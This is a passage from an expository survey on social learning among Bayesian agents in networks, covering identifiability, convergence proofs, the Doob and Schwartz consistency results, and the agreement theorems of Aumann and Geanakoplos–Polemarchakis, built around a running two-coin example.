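# Social learning in networks of Bayesian agents: how beliefs converge on the true hypothesis

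## Agents, evidence, beliefs and networks

Social learning occurs when agents revise their beliefs in response to what other agents say or do. Economists, engineers and mathematicians study it with models in which a network of agents tries to find out which of several descriptions of the world is true. The agents may represent people, firms, sensors or computer programs. Much of the research is about whether a group can find the truth when no member has enough evidence to find it alone.

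Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2010), in *Opinion Dynamics and Learning in Social Networks*, trace the study of social learning to the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the eighteenth century that a large group can pool its members' information if everyone reports honestly. They also describe a country fair, reported by Francis Galton in 1907, where some 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was within one percent of the true weight. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described agents who repeatedly average one another's opinions. Economic models of many agents who learn from one another by Bayesian reasoning date mostly from the early 1990s, according to Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*.

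Galton's fairgoers all looked at the same ox, but a group's task is harder when each member sees a different aspect of the problem. *Social Learning and Distributed Hypothesis Testing* (Lalitha, Javidi and Sarwate, 2014) describes six cheap radar sensors for locating a target in three-dimensional space. Two sensors sit on each of the three axes, and each can sense the target's position only along its own axis. Its noisy readings eventually reveal which of four intervals on that axis contains the target. With four intervals on each axis, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible locations. A sensor on the x-axis can narrow these to 16 but no further, however long it runs. Combining its readings with those from a y-axis sensor leaves 4 locations, and adding readings from a z-axis sensor leaves one.

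Medicine has human versions of this. *Learning to diagnose collaboratively* gives the example of a tumor board, where physicians from different specialties diagnose jointly by exchanging what they know about a patient. Sometimes only one member of a clinical team holds a relevant fact, such as how the patient is feeling now. *Zoom and its Discontents*, a paper on group decisions in pediatric cardiology, reports that teams reached wrong diagnoses significantly more often in such cases than in control cases. The review *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making* reports that physician groups did better when prompted to pool all their information before deciding. These findings concern people, not ideal reasoners, but they show why the members of a group need to share the evidence they hold.

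### Hypotheses, signals and Bayes' rule

A hypothesis is one of the candidate descriptions of the world, exactly one of which is true. Many papers call it a state. A signal is private evidence that an agent receives in a given period. A likelihood is the probability that the agent's model assigns to a signal if a certain hypothesis is true. An agent's belief is the set of probabilities it currently assigns to the hypotheses, and its prior is the belief it starts with.

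We use a small example throughout. There are three hypotheses, h1, h2 and h3, and h1 is true, but the agents don't know this. Agents A and B each toss their own coin once per period and see only their own result. Given the true hypothesis, all tosses are independent. Both agents start with a prior of one third on each hypothesis. The chance of heads depends on the hypothesis as follows.

| | h1 (true) | h2 | h3 |
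|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance of heads | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B's chance of heads | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| A's belief after one head | 0.389 | 0.389 | 0.222 |
| B's belief after one head | 0.389 | 0.222 | 0.389 |

The lower rows come from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the signal, then rescales the results to sum to one. For A the likelihoods of a head are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, which sum to 1.8. Since the prior was uniform, A's new belief is 0.7/1.8, 0.7/1.8 and 0.4/1.8.

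A's coin behaves identically under h1 and h2, so no number of tosses will change A's odds between them. Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian social learning*, call such hypotheses observationally equivalent for A. B likewise cannot distinguish h1 from h3. But together the two agents can rule out both false hypotheses, a condition called global identifiability. *Distributed Detection* (2014) simulates a larger version of this structure, with 50 agents and 51 hypotheses, where each agent cannot distinguish the truth from one particular false hypothesis.

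Bayes' rule is easier to follow over many signals if one works with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Write μ for the belief before a signal s, μ′ for the belief after it, and ℓ for the likelihood. Then

log( μ′(h1) / μ′(h3) ) = log( μ(h1) / μ(h3) ) + log( ℓ(s given h1) / ℓ(s given h3) ).

In the log-odds, the rescaling cancels because it affects both hypotheses equally, and multiplication becomes addition. Each signal adds a fixed amount, its log-likelihood ratio. For A, a head adds log(0.7/0.4), or about 0.56 in natural logarithms, to the log-odds of h1 over h3, and a tail subtracts log(0.6/0.3), about 0.69. Neither result changes the log-odds of h1 over h2. The order of the tosses makes no difference, so A's whole history can be summarized by the number of heads and the number of tails.

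Independent evidence from different agents adds up in the same way. Someone who saw one head from A and one from B would multiply the likelihoods (0.49 for h1, 0.28 for each of the others) and get beliefs of 0.467, 0.267 and 0.267. This puts the true hypothesis, h1, ahead, which neither agent's toss could do alone. Theorems in this field usually require full-support priors, which give every hypothesis a probability above zero, because a prior of zero is a log-odds of minus infinity, which no finite amount of evidence can raise.

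### How much a signal tells, and what "with probability one" means

Single signals can mislead. When h1 is true, A still sees tails 30 percent of the time, and each tail favors h3. What decides the matter in the long run is the average contribution per toss, with the averaging done under the true hypothesis:

0.7 × log(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.6) ≈ 0.184.

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of h1 from h3 for agent A. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the signals have the same distribution under both hypotheses, as A's do under h1 and h2. Swapping the hypotheses changes its value, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. If h3 were true, A's average evidence for h3 against h1 would be about 0.192 per toss. Lalitha and colleagues use KL divergence to measure how well an agent can tell two hypotheses apart, because an agent working alone rejects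 a false hypothesis exponentially fast at this rate. If A tosses 50 times and gets the expected 35 heads and 15 tails, the log-odds of h1 over h3 are then about 9.2, or odds of roughly 9,800 to one.

An unlucky run could still mislead A. If every toss came up tails forever, A would become certain of h3. This is possible, but the probability of ten straight tails under h1 is already only about six in a million, and it shrinks toward zero as the run grows. A belief converges with probability one, or "almost surely", when the set of infinite signal sequences on which it fails to converge has probability zero. From here on, an agent learns the truth when its belief in the true hypothesis tends to one with probability one. This definition concerns only the limit and does not guarantee that an agent will be right by any particular time.

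Learning the truth requires more than learning to predict, and Jadbabaie and colleagues distinguish the two. In the example, A on its own ends up with probability one half on h1, one half on h2 and zero on h3. It then forecasts heads with probability 0.7, which is correct. A's own observations will always be consistent with this forecast, but only B can supply the evidence A needs to determine whether h1 or h2 is true.

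### Networks and influence

A directed network shows who hears whom. An arrow from B to A means that A hears B, but B may not hear A. An agent's neighbors are the agents it hears. The network is strongly connected if information can travel along the arrows from every agent to every other, directly or through others. Few links can be enough. In one example from Jadbabaie and colleagues, seven agents form a ring and each hears only the next one, so news from any agent reaches all the others in at most six steps.

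When agents combine beliefs by some kind of averaging, each agent divides a total weight of one among itself and its neighbors. The share it gives to a neighbor is that neighbor's influence weight. Papers arrange these weights in a matrix in different but equivalent ways. Lalitha and colleagues put the weights each agent assigns in a row, while *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning* (Scala, Carpentiero and colleagues, 2026) puts them in a column.

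Direct weights understate or overstate how much an agent matters, because influence also passes through intermediaries. Take weights that Lalitha and colleagues use for a pair of agents: A gives 0.9 to itself and 0.1 to B, while B gives 0.4 to A and 0.6 to itself. Let v stand for long-run influence. An agent's long-run influence is the sum, over everyone who listens to it (itself included), of the listener's own long-run influence times the weight the listener gives it. For A this means

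v(A) = 0.9 × v(A) + 0.4 × v(B).

So 0.1 × v(A) = 0.4 × v(B), which means A has four times B's influence. Their influences must sum to one, so v(A) = 0.8 and v(B) = 0.2.

*Naïve Learning in Social Networks* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) analyzes a model in which each agent starts with a number and replaces it in every period with a weighted average of the numbers it hears. After t periods the numbers are p(t) = Tᵗ p(0), where T is the matrix of weights and p(0) lists the starting numbers. If A starts at 0.5 and B at 1, they move to 0.55 and 0.80 after one period and to 0.575 and 0.70 after two. The gap halves each period, and both approach 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, the average of their starting numbers weighted by long-run influence.

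The vector v has several names, including eigenvector centrality and the Perron vector. Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, point out that it is also the PageRank vector from web search. They add that if all links run both ways and every agent spreads its weight equally over itself and its neighbors, an agent's long-run influence is proportional to the number of agents it hears, itself included.

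Strong connectivity guarantees that every entry of v is above zero. Without it, an agent can have no influence. If A stopped listening to B and gave itself a weight of one, the same calculation would give v(A) = 1 and v(B) = 0. Repeated averaging needs a further condition to converge, because two agents who adopted each other's number every period would have equal influence but would go on swapping forever. In a strongly connected network, it is enough that at least one agent keeps some weight on its own view.

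The weights describe who listens to whom, not how well informed each agent is. A would keep its 0.8 even if its coin were fair under every hypothesis, so that its flips gave no evidence about which one is true.

### Three choices that separate the theorems

Theorems about social learning share most of these terms but reach very different conclusions. Much of the difference comes from modeling choices about when evidence arrives, what agents can see of one another, and how they reason.

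In DeGroot-style models, each agent receives a single signal at the start and afterwards only communicates with other agents, so A and B could never become certain. Even with perfect pooling, their belief in the truth would be 0.467 if both tossed heads and only 0.2 if both tossed tails, which has probability 0.09. Beliefs in such a model can approach certainty only as the number of agents grows. In the model of Jadbabaie and colleagues, every agent receives a new signal in every period, so even a small group can learn the truth.

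Agents could in principle share their raw signals, but most models don't allow it. Scala and colleagues cite privacy and limits on power, memory and communication as reasons. Jadbabaie and colleagues add that personal experience is often hard to convey, and that agents with different kinds of signals still hold beliefs about the same hypotheses. Sending a belief can also take less data than sending a raw signal. In one simulation by Lalitha and colleagues, a belief took 32 bytes to send, while the raw observation could have taken 800.

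Many economic models are stricter still and let agents see only one another's actions, such as a purchase or a vote. An action usually reveals less than a belief. B gives h2 a probability of 0.222 after one head and 0.085 after three. B declines to bet on h2 in both cases, so a neighbor can tell them apart only by hearing B's beliefs. Mossel and Tamuz warn that models which differ only in how coarse the actions are can have "widely disparate outcomes".

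The remaining choice is how agents reason. An exact Bayesian agent applies Bayes' rule to everything it has seen, including the full history of its neighbors' reports, so it must work out where each report came from. Suppose A tosses a head and tells B its belief, which raises B's log-odds of h1 over h3 by 0.56. When B reports back, all of that 0.56 comes from A's own toss, since B's coin cannot separate h1 from h3. An exact agent recognizes this and adds nothing, while a careless one counts the toss twice and moves from odds of 1.75 to about 3.06. In a large network, keeping track of repeated evidence requires assumptions about who heard what from whom. Agents who follow a simple rule don't track it and just average what they hear. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a middle group, quasi-Bayesian agents, who apply Bayes' rule to part of their information and ignore the rest or handle it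 by some other method.

The choice between simple rules and exact Bayesian reasoning depends partly on taste. Mossel and Tamuz note that both camps appeal to simplicity. Defenders of simple rules say that such rules assume less about people, while defenders of exact reasoning answer that anyone free to pick the rule can produce whatever result they like. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar treat Bayesian models as a benchmark because the evidence available when they wrote could not settle which rule of thumb people follow. Mossel and Tamuz regard the models as allegories at most when applied to human societies. An engineer, by contrast, chooses the rule for the radar sensors and programs it in, so a theorem about the rule applies to the sensors as long as the assumptions about noise and communication links hold.

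## When evidence can single out the true hypothesis

A group can learn only what its members' signals can reveal, however well it communicates. The simplest case is a single agent with finitely many hypotheses. The agent gives the true hypothesis a prior above zero, its signals are independent over time, and its likelihoods correctly describe how the signals are generated. If the signal distribution under each false hypothesis differs from the one under the true hypothesis, the agent learns the truth. Statisticians call this Bayesian consistency.

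### The proof for one agent

The proof compares the true hypothesis with one false hypothesis at a time. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) gives the proof for an agent trying to identify which of several candidate mechanisms produces the outcomes it observes. The same steps apply to agent A's coin in the running example, with h1 true and h3 false.

1. Let L(t) be the log-odds of h1 over h3 after t tosses. Toss number k adds its log-likelihood ratio X(k), so L(t) = L(0) + X(1) + … + X(t).
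2. When h1 is true, the X(k) are independent and share one distribution. Their mean is the KL divergence D, about 0.184 for A. By the strong law of large numbers, their average tends to D with probability one.
3. L(0) is a fixed number, so L(0)/t tends to zero and L(t)/t tends to D. Since D is above zero, L(t) grows without bound, roughly as D × t.
4. A's belief in h3 equals its belief in h1 times exp(−L(t)). Belief in h1 is at most one, so belief in h3 shrinks to zero, at the exponential rate D.

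If an agent can distinguish every false hypothesis from the truth, its belief in each false hypothesis converges to zero by the same argument. For each one, the law of large numbers can fail only on a set of signal sequences with probability zero, and finitely many such sets together still have probability zero. Since beliefs sum to one, the agent's belief in the true hypothesis converges to one with probability one. Belief in the false hypothesis with the smallest D shrinks most slowly, so that D determines the speed of convergence.

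*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) works through a symmetric case with two hypotheses and two signals, where each hypothesis produces its own typical signal with probability q, which is above one half. An agent with prior p on the true hypothesis then has the belief

1 / ( 1 + ((1 − p)/p) × ((1 − q)/q)ⁿ ),

where n is the lead of the true hypothesis's typical signal over the other one. Suppose q is 0.7 and the agent starts with only 0.01 on the truth. A lead of 6 brings the belief to 0.62, and a lead of 12 brings it to 0.996. The lead grows by 0.4 per signal on average, so this takes about 15 and 30 signals.

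### What the proof needs

The prior enters only through L(0), so the evidence eventually outweighs it if L(0) is finite. If agent A initially considered h3 a thousand times more likely than h1, L(0) would be −6.9. With L rising by an average of 0.184 per toss, A would need about 38 tosses on average to reach even odds.

With a prior of zero on h1, L(0) is minus infinity and the sum stays there. Suppose A gives zero to h1 and one half each to h2 and h3. Its tosses rule out h3, so A becomes certain of h2. B starts from the same prior, but its tosses rule out h2, so it becomes certain of h3. Both are now certain of a false hypothesis, and they disagree, yet each predicts the correct probabilities for its own coin. The proof requires a positive prior only on the true hypothesis, but an agent that doesn't know which one is true can only guarantee this by giving every hypothesis a positive prior.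 In a group, the effect of one agent's zero depends on how beliefs are averaged. Linear averaging lets the agent regain some belief in the hypothesis from others who support it, while geometric averaging gives the hypothesis zero if any of the averaged beliefs does.

D measures how well the signals distinguish the true hypothesis from the false one. If D is zero, as it is for A between h1 and h2, every X(k) is zero and the log-odds stay at L(0). If D is infinite because some signal is possible under the truth and impossible under the false hypothesis, one such signal rules out the false hypothesis. The proof also relies on correct likelihoods, since step 2 takes the average under the distribution that actually produces the signals, and a misspecified model can make that average favor the false hypothesis.

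Agents can learn the truth even if no single signal favors it over all its rivals. *On Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Molavi and Jadbabaie, 2011) gives the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 under the true hypothesis, 1/4 under one rival and 3/5 under another. A head favors the 3/5 rival most, and a tail favors the 1/4 rival most. But one head followed by two tails is most probable under the truth, with probability 0.148, compared with 0.141 under the 1/4 rival and 0.096 under the 3/5 rival. An earlier proof for agents who average beliefs had assumed that each agent has a single "revealing" signal, and Molavi and Jadbabaie showed that this assumption was unnecessary. Learning can still be slow, because the KL divergence from the 1/4 rival is only 0.017, so going from even odds to a thousand to one takes around 400 tosses.

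### From one agent to a group

The hypotheses that survive an agent's own evidence form a set. For agent i, write

Eᵢ = { h : ℓᵢ(s given h) = ℓᵢ(s given the truth) for every signal s }.

This set contains the truth and every hypothesis that is observationally equivalent to it for agent i. An agent with a full-support prior who works alone ends up with all its belief inside Eᵢ, divided in the same proportions as in its prior. Global identifiability then means that the agents' sets have only the truth in common:

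E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ … ∩ Eₙ = { the truth }.

In the running example, A's set is {h1, h2} and B's is {h1, h3}, so only h1 is in both. *Social Learning with Partial Information Sharing* (Bordignon, Matta and Sayed, 2020) states the same condition in terms of KL divergence: for each false hypothesis, at least one agent must have a divergence above zero. It calls such an agent "clear-sighted" for that hypothesis.

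An outside observer who saw every toss by A and B would see the log-odds of h1 over each false hypothesis grow by 0.184 per period. After 50 typical periods, the observer would give h1 a probability of about 0.9998, while A alone would still give it one half. Global identifiability thus guarantees that the agents together have enough evidence to identify the true hypothesis, but whether that evidence reaches everyone depends on what the agents tell each other and how they use it.

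The sets depend on which hypothesis is true. If h2 were true, B could learn it alone, because B's coin lands heads with probability 0.4 only under h2. Likewise, A could learn h3 alone. If h1 were true, neither could learn it alone, because A's coin behaves the same way under h2 and B's coin behaves the same way under h3. Since no agent knows in advance which hypothesis is true, the theorem of Jadbabaie and colleagues for exact Bayesian agents requires that, for every pair of hypotheses, at least one agent can tell the two apart.

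Their ring of seven agents has the same structure on a larger scale. There are eight hypotheses, the truth and seven false ones numbered 1 to 7. Agent i's coin lands heads with probability i/(i+1) under false hypothesis i and 1/(i+1)² under all the others. For agent 1 these probabilities are 1/2 and 1/4, and for agent 7 they are 7/8 and 1/64. Agent i can therefore exclude only false hypothesis i. If it starts with probability 1/8 on each hypothesis, even unlimited tosses of its own coin only raise this to 1/7 on each of the seven that remain. But the truth is the only hypothesis that no agent can exclude, so the group can identify it.

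The ring needs evidence from every agent to single out the true hypothesis. If agent 4's coin stopped giving evidence, false hypothesis 4 would remain possible forever, however many tosses the other six made. The agents also gather evidence at different rates. Agent 7 gains about 1.97 in log-odds per toss against its false hypothesis, roughly 15 times the 0.13 that agent 1 gains against its own.

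If all agents have identical likelihoods, they also have identical sets of hypotheses that they cannot distinguish from the true one, so the intersection of these sets is no smaller than each set. As Jadbabaie and colleagues point out, each agent could then learn as much in the long run from its own signals. Communication can still help such a group learn faster, because more signals arrive per period.

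### Why the condition concerns each agent's own signals

Global identifiability compares the distributions of each agent's signals separately. Jadbabaie and colleagues use an example with two coins to show that a weaker condition, that the joint distribution of everyone's signals differs between hypotheses, is not enough.

Two agents each toss a coin once per period. Under the hypothesis "match", both coins land heads or both land tails, each with probability one half. Under "differ", one coin lands heads and the other tails, and each arrangement has probability one half. Anyone who saw both coins would know the truth after one period, but each agent sees only one coin, which lands heads half the time under either hypothesis. Every toss therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.5 = 1, and neither agent's belief ever changes.

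Exchanging beliefs doesn't help the agents. If both start with a belief of one half, agent 1 reports one half whether it sees a head or a tail. Agent 2 therefore learns nothing from the report, even if it is an exact Bayesian agent that knows the full joint distribution. If agent 1 reported the toss itself, agent 2 could tell which hypothesis is true. The evidence is in the relation between the two coins, which the agents can't convey by reporting only their beliefs about the hypotheses.

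A third hypothesis could change this for exact Bayesian agents. Suppose it were also possible that agent 1's coin favors heads. Agent 1's belief in that possibility would rise after a head and fall after a tail. If agent 2 were exact and knew the joint distribution, it could work out agent 1's toss from the reported belief, compare it with its own toss, and discover whether the coins match. So exact agents can sometimes learn without global identifiability. Agents who average beliefs can't do this. Molavi and Jadbabaie prove in *Aggregate Observational Distinguishability is Necessary and Sufficient for Social Learning* that no such agent learns the truth if some hypothesis is equivalent to it for everyone and at least one agent gives that hypothesis a positive prior.

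Working with each agent's own signals is also more practical. Bordignon and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an agent to know how its signals depend on those of every other agent in the network, and models in this field usually give each agent likelihoods for its own signals only. The condition remains valid even if signals are correlated across agents in the same period.

### Correct forecasts without the truth

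On its own, A learns to forecast its coin correctly without learning whether h1 or h2 is true. The same is true of any agent whose set Eᵢ contains more than the truth, because all the hypotheses in the set imply the same forecast, however the agent divides its belief among them. Suppose one copy of A starts out believing h1 is nine times as likely as h2, and another copy believes the reverse. They would end up agreeing about every future toss, but each would still favor its original hypothesis by nine to one.

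Jadbabaie and colleagues count an agent's forecasts as correct only if they are right for any finite number of future signals, which is stricter than requiring a correct forecast of the next signal alone. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and an agent is evenly split between 0.6 and 0.8. The agent correctly gives the next toss a 0.7 probability of heads, but it gives two heads in a row a probability of (0.36 + 0.64)/2 = 0.50, when the correct value is 0.49. Agent A on its own also passes this stricter test, because the chance of two heads is 0.49 under both of its remaining hypotheses.

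A's ignorance affects only its forecasts about other agents. A assigns probability one half to each of h1 and h2, so it forecasts heads on B's next toss with probability (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55. The true chance is 0.7, and A's own tosses will never correct the error. A whole group can be similarly ignorant. In the matching-coins example, both agents forecast their own coins perfectly and agree with each other, but neither knows anything about which hypothesis is true.

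### Infinitely many hypotheses

Most theorems about learning in networks assume a finite list of hypotheses, but many ordinary problems have infinitely many. A coin's chance of heads, for example, could be any number between 0 and 1, and a prior spread evenly over that range gives each exact value probability zero. In such problems, a prior is therefore said to have full support if it gives positive probability to every neighborhood of every hypothesis, however small, and an agent learns the truth if its belief in each neighborhood of the truth tends to one.

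The proof for one agent no longer works because it removes false hypotheses one at a time. With infinitely many, each one's probability can tend to zero while their combined probability does not. In 1949, Joseph Doob found a different proof, which starts from the fact that a Bayesian agent expects its belief to stay the same on average after the next signal. For example, agent A begins with probability 1/3 on h3. A thinks the next toss will be heads with probability 0.6, which would lower that belief to 0.222, or tails with probability 0.4, which would raise it to 0.5. The average is 1/3 again. Mathematicians call such a sequence of beliefs a martingale, and a martingale that stays between zero and one must converge with probability one. An infinite run of signals also reveals how often each outcome occurs, which identifies the true hypothesis if no two hypotheses give the same distribution.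 The agent's belief therefore converges to certainty in the true hypothesis.

This argument needs few assumptions, but its "probability one" is calculated from the agent's own prior. Miller (2018) explains in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* that the theorem guarantees learning for a set of hypotheses to which the prior gives probability one, but doesn't identify the exceptions outside that set. An agent who is certain of one hypothesis from the start satisfies the theorem trivially and learns nothing if any other is true. Miller thinks critics exaggerate this problem. With finitely many unknown numbers and a prior density that is positive everywhere, the exceptions have total length, area or volume zero. They can be much more extensive when a hypothesis has infinitely many unknown components, and an agent still can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular hypothesis is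 an exception.

Any hypothesis with positive prior probability must be in Doob's set. An infinite list of hypotheses therefore doesn't prevent convergence if every hypothesis on it, including the true one, has positive prior probability. Convergence can fail when the prior gives positive probability to every neighborhood of the truth but not to the truth itself. Diaconis and Freedman (1986) state in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* that full support is still enough when signals have finitely many possible values, as with a coin or a die. Full support may not be enough for what they call an infinite die, which can land on any positive whole number. They describe a prior that David Freedman constructed in 1963 for signals from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. Every neighborhood of that distribution has positive prior probability, yet the agent becomes certain of a geometric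 distribution with parameter 3/4.

*On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) describes a simplified version of a later construction by Freedman that shows how this can happen. Suppose the true die lands on m with probability 1/2ᵐ. The agent's prior gives probability one half to a wrong distribution Q, which is geometric with parameter 1/4. It divides the other half among hypotheses G₁, G₂, G₃, ..., where Gₘ is the true distribution except that the number m can never occur. For large m, Gₘ is almost identical to the truth, so every neighborhood of the truth has positive prior probability, but a single roll of m rules out Gₘ.

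Now suppose the prior on Gₘ shrinks extremely fast, in proportion to exp(−4ᵐ). After 1,000 rolls, the numbers 1 to 7 will almost certainly all have come up. The surviving hypotheses start at G₈ and have a combined prior of around exp(−65,536). Q describes the die poorly, but its log-odds against these hypotheses fall by only about 0.288 per roll, or 288 in total. The agent is therefore virtually certain of Q, and becomes more so as the rolls continue. A less extreme prior would have let it learn the truth.

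Lorraine Schwartz published a condition in 1965 that excludes this failure. For every δ above zero, the prior must give positive probability to the set of hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth is below δ. In the die example, the divergence is infinite for every Gₘ and 0.288 for Q, so the condition fails for any δ below 0.288. Schwartz also requires a statistical test that can separate the truth from everything outside a given neighborhood, with error probabilities that tend to zero. The test makes the weight of distant hypotheses shrink at some exponential rate, while the weight of hypotheses within δ of the truth shrinks at a rate of at most about δ per signal. If δ is below the first rate, the nearby hypotheses eventually outweigh the distant ones. As *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) notes, Schwartz's result improves on Doob's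 theorem because it leaves no unidentified exceptions.

Schwartz's condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Kleijn's example, signals fall in an interval of width one whose location is unknown. Any wrong location rules out some signals that can occur, so its KL divergence is infinite. No prior can therefore meet the condition, but the agent still finds the right location.

How worrying the failures are depends on how one counts them. Freedman proved in 1965 that, for the infinite die, the combinations of truth and prior that lead to learning form a topologically negligible set. Yet by Doob's theorem, every agent assigns probability one to being in such a combination. Kleijn reads Freedman's result as showing only that a condition on the prior was missing, and notes that Schwartz had supplied it. Diaconis and Freedman add that any prior on the infinite die can be approximated by one that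 leads to the truth, whatever the truth is. But *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) shows that even a small change can make a prior fail, because one that always works may stop working after someone mixes in some extra probability on one favored distribution.

Diaconis and Freedman showed that Bayesian estimates can also go wrong with a type of prior that statisticians had already proposed for a standard problem. This answers defenders of Bayesian methods who could object that nobody would use Freedman's 1963 prior. The problem is to estimate a fixed quantity from measurements whose random errors have an unknown but symmetric distribution. For some error distributions with three peaks, the estimate settles near a value above the true one about half the time and near a value equally far below it the other half. The ordinary mean or median of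 the measurements would have given the right answer.

Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, describes an even simpler mistake that he came across as a peer reviewer. An analyst has an initial guess at an unknown distribution and wants to learn from the data how much weight to give it. Under the standard model, a Dirichlet process, some observations should be exactly equal, and the more weight the guess gets, the fewer such ties there should be. Measurements on a continuous scale never tie, so each new one counts as evidence for the guess, whether or not the guess is any good. The outcome depends on how probable very large weights are under the prior. With a half-normal prior, which makes them extremely improbable, the analyst learns the true distribution. With a standard exponential prior, about 32 percent of the final answer is still the initial guess,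 however much data arrives. With a half-Cauchy prior, which leaves large weights fairly probable, the analyst ends up certain of the initial guess.

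## Proofs for exact Bayesian agents who share beliefs

The first theorems about exact Bayesian agents concern two people who each receive one private signal and then talk. These theorems explain why the two come to agree. Whether they agree on the truth depends on how their signals are related and on whether new signals keep arriving.

### Why exact agents end up agreeing

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current beliefs about a hypothesis are common knowledge, then those beliefs are equal, no matter how much their evidence differs. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

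Two agents can know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Aumann shows this with an example equivalent to rolling a fair four-sided die. The hypothesis is that the die shows 1 or 4. Ann learns only whether the roll is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Bob learns only whether it is a 4. Suppose the die shows 1. Ann gives the hypothesis a probability of 1/2, and Bob, who still considers 1, 2 and 3 possible, gives it 1/3. Ann knows Bob's belief because she knows the roll isn't a 4. Bob knows Ann's because it would be 1/2 after a high roll too. But Bob thinks the die may show 3, and in that case Ann wouldn't know whether his belief was 1/3 or 1. Their beliefs are therefore not common knowledge, so they can differ.

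To prove the theorem, let C be the smallest set of cases that Ann and Bob commonly know to contain the true one. Ann's information divides C into groups of cases that she can't tell apart. If her belief is common knowledge, it must be the same number, a, in every group, so the hypothesis has probability a over C. Bob's information may divide C into different groups, but by the same argument, if his belief is b in all of them, the hypothesis has probability b over C. Ann and Bob share a prior, so these two probabilities are equal and a = b. In the die example, C contains all four faces. Ann's belief is 1/2 in both of her groups, but Bob's is 1/3 in one of his and 1 in the other, so his belief isn't common knowledge.

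People often disagree about probabilities even when they respect each other's opinions. Aumann accepted that this might be evidence against the assumption of a shared prior, but he didn't find it conclusive, because people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) studied how two people reach common knowledge by announcing their beliefs back and forth. In the die example, the exchange goes as follows.

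1. Ann announces 1/2. Bob learns nothing, because she would have announced this after any roll.
2. Bob announces 1/3. Ann and Bob now both know that the die doesn't show 4, and each knows that the other knows it.
3. Ann announces 1/2 again. This time Bob does learn something. After a high roll, Ann would now know that the die shows 3 and would announce 0.
4. Bob rules out 3, which leaves 1 and 2, and announces 1/2.

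Such exchanges always end in agreement, as Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall in *Rational dialogues*. When there are finitely many possible signals, this is because every informative announcement rules out at least one of finitely many possibilities. Once announcements stop being informative, the beliefs are common knowledge and must be equal by Aumann's theorem. But an exchange can look stuck for a long time. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct an example in which both people repeat the same conflicting beliefs for n − 1 steps and agree at step n.

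Listeners also can't always tell how much evidence supports an announced belief. Aumann considers two people who start with a uniform prior over a coin's chance of heads. Someone who has seen a single head assigns probability 2/3 to heads on the next toss, and so does someone who has seen three heads and a tail. A listener who doesn't know how many tosses the speaker saw must consider both possibilities, and the two may need several more announcements to agree.

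### When agreement leaves evidence unused

Agents can agree without having pooled their evidence. In the matching-coins example, beliefs of one half are common knowledge from the start, and nobody learns anything. *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2013) describes a version for any number of agents. Each agent sees one fair coin, and the hypothesis is that the total number of heads is odd. Their coins together determine whether the hypothesis is true, but every agent reports a belief of one half.

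Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare, in the sense that with probability one, two agents reach the fully pooled belief in a single step. Different evidence usually leads to at least slightly different beliefs, so each agent can infer the other's evidence from their exact belief. The result is less reassuring when people round their beliefs or when the problem has a built-in symmetry, as with the coins.

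More communication doesn't always help. *A General Framework for Rational Learning in Social Networks* (Mueller-Frank, 2010) gives an example with three agents who each receive one signal. Their first beliefs are 1/3, 7/18 and 5/12, and pooling all three signals would give 1/4. If each agent hears the other two, all three announce 1/2 in the second round. The first and third agents would also have announced 1/2 if they had received another signal that the others still consider possible, so nobody learns anything more and the group stays at 1/2.

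If the first and third agents can hear only the second, they know less after the first round, and their next announcements depend more on their own signals. Both announce 2/5, but with other signals they would have announced 1/2 or 0. The second agent can therefore work out both signals and announces 1/4, which the other two adopt in the following round. The network with fewer links thus pools all the evidence, unlike the complete network.

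Mossel and colleagues found a condition that prevents this kind of failure. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses and the agents' signals are independent given the hypothesis. If the agents' beliefs become common knowledge, however they communicate, the common belief equals the one they would have reached by sharing all their signals.

The proof starts from all the situations that lead to one particular common belief. In these situations, an agent's own signal gives no further information about the hypothesis, because the agent has already taken it into account and still holds the common belief. The fully pooled belief is therefore uncorrelated with each agent's log-likelihood ratio, and so with the sum of these ratios. But when signals are independent, the pooled belief is an increasing function of that sum, and a quantity that varies always correlates with an increasing function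 of itself. The sum therefore can't vary, so only one pooled belief is compatible with the common one.

The coins fail this condition because, given the hypothesis, each coin depends on the others. If the agents' log-likelihood ratios are merely uncorrelated given the hypothesis, some evidence may remain unused. Mossel and colleagues show that even then, the chance that n agents settle on the wrong hypothesis is at most 4D/(n + D), where the constant D measures how noisy the signals are.

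### The theorem for continual evidence

When signals arrive in every period, agents can learn the truth without having to reconstruct each other's signals. Jadbabaie and colleagues prove this for exact Bayesian agents who hear their neighbors' beliefs after every period. They make three main assumptions:

- The network is strongly connected.
- All agents share a full-support prior over a finite list of hypotheses.
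- No two hypotheses are observationally equivalent for every agent.

Under these assumptions, every agent learns the truth. Agents A and B from the running example illustrate the proof. There, h1 is true, but A can't distinguish h1 from h2 using its coin, and B can't distinguish h1 from h3 using its coin.

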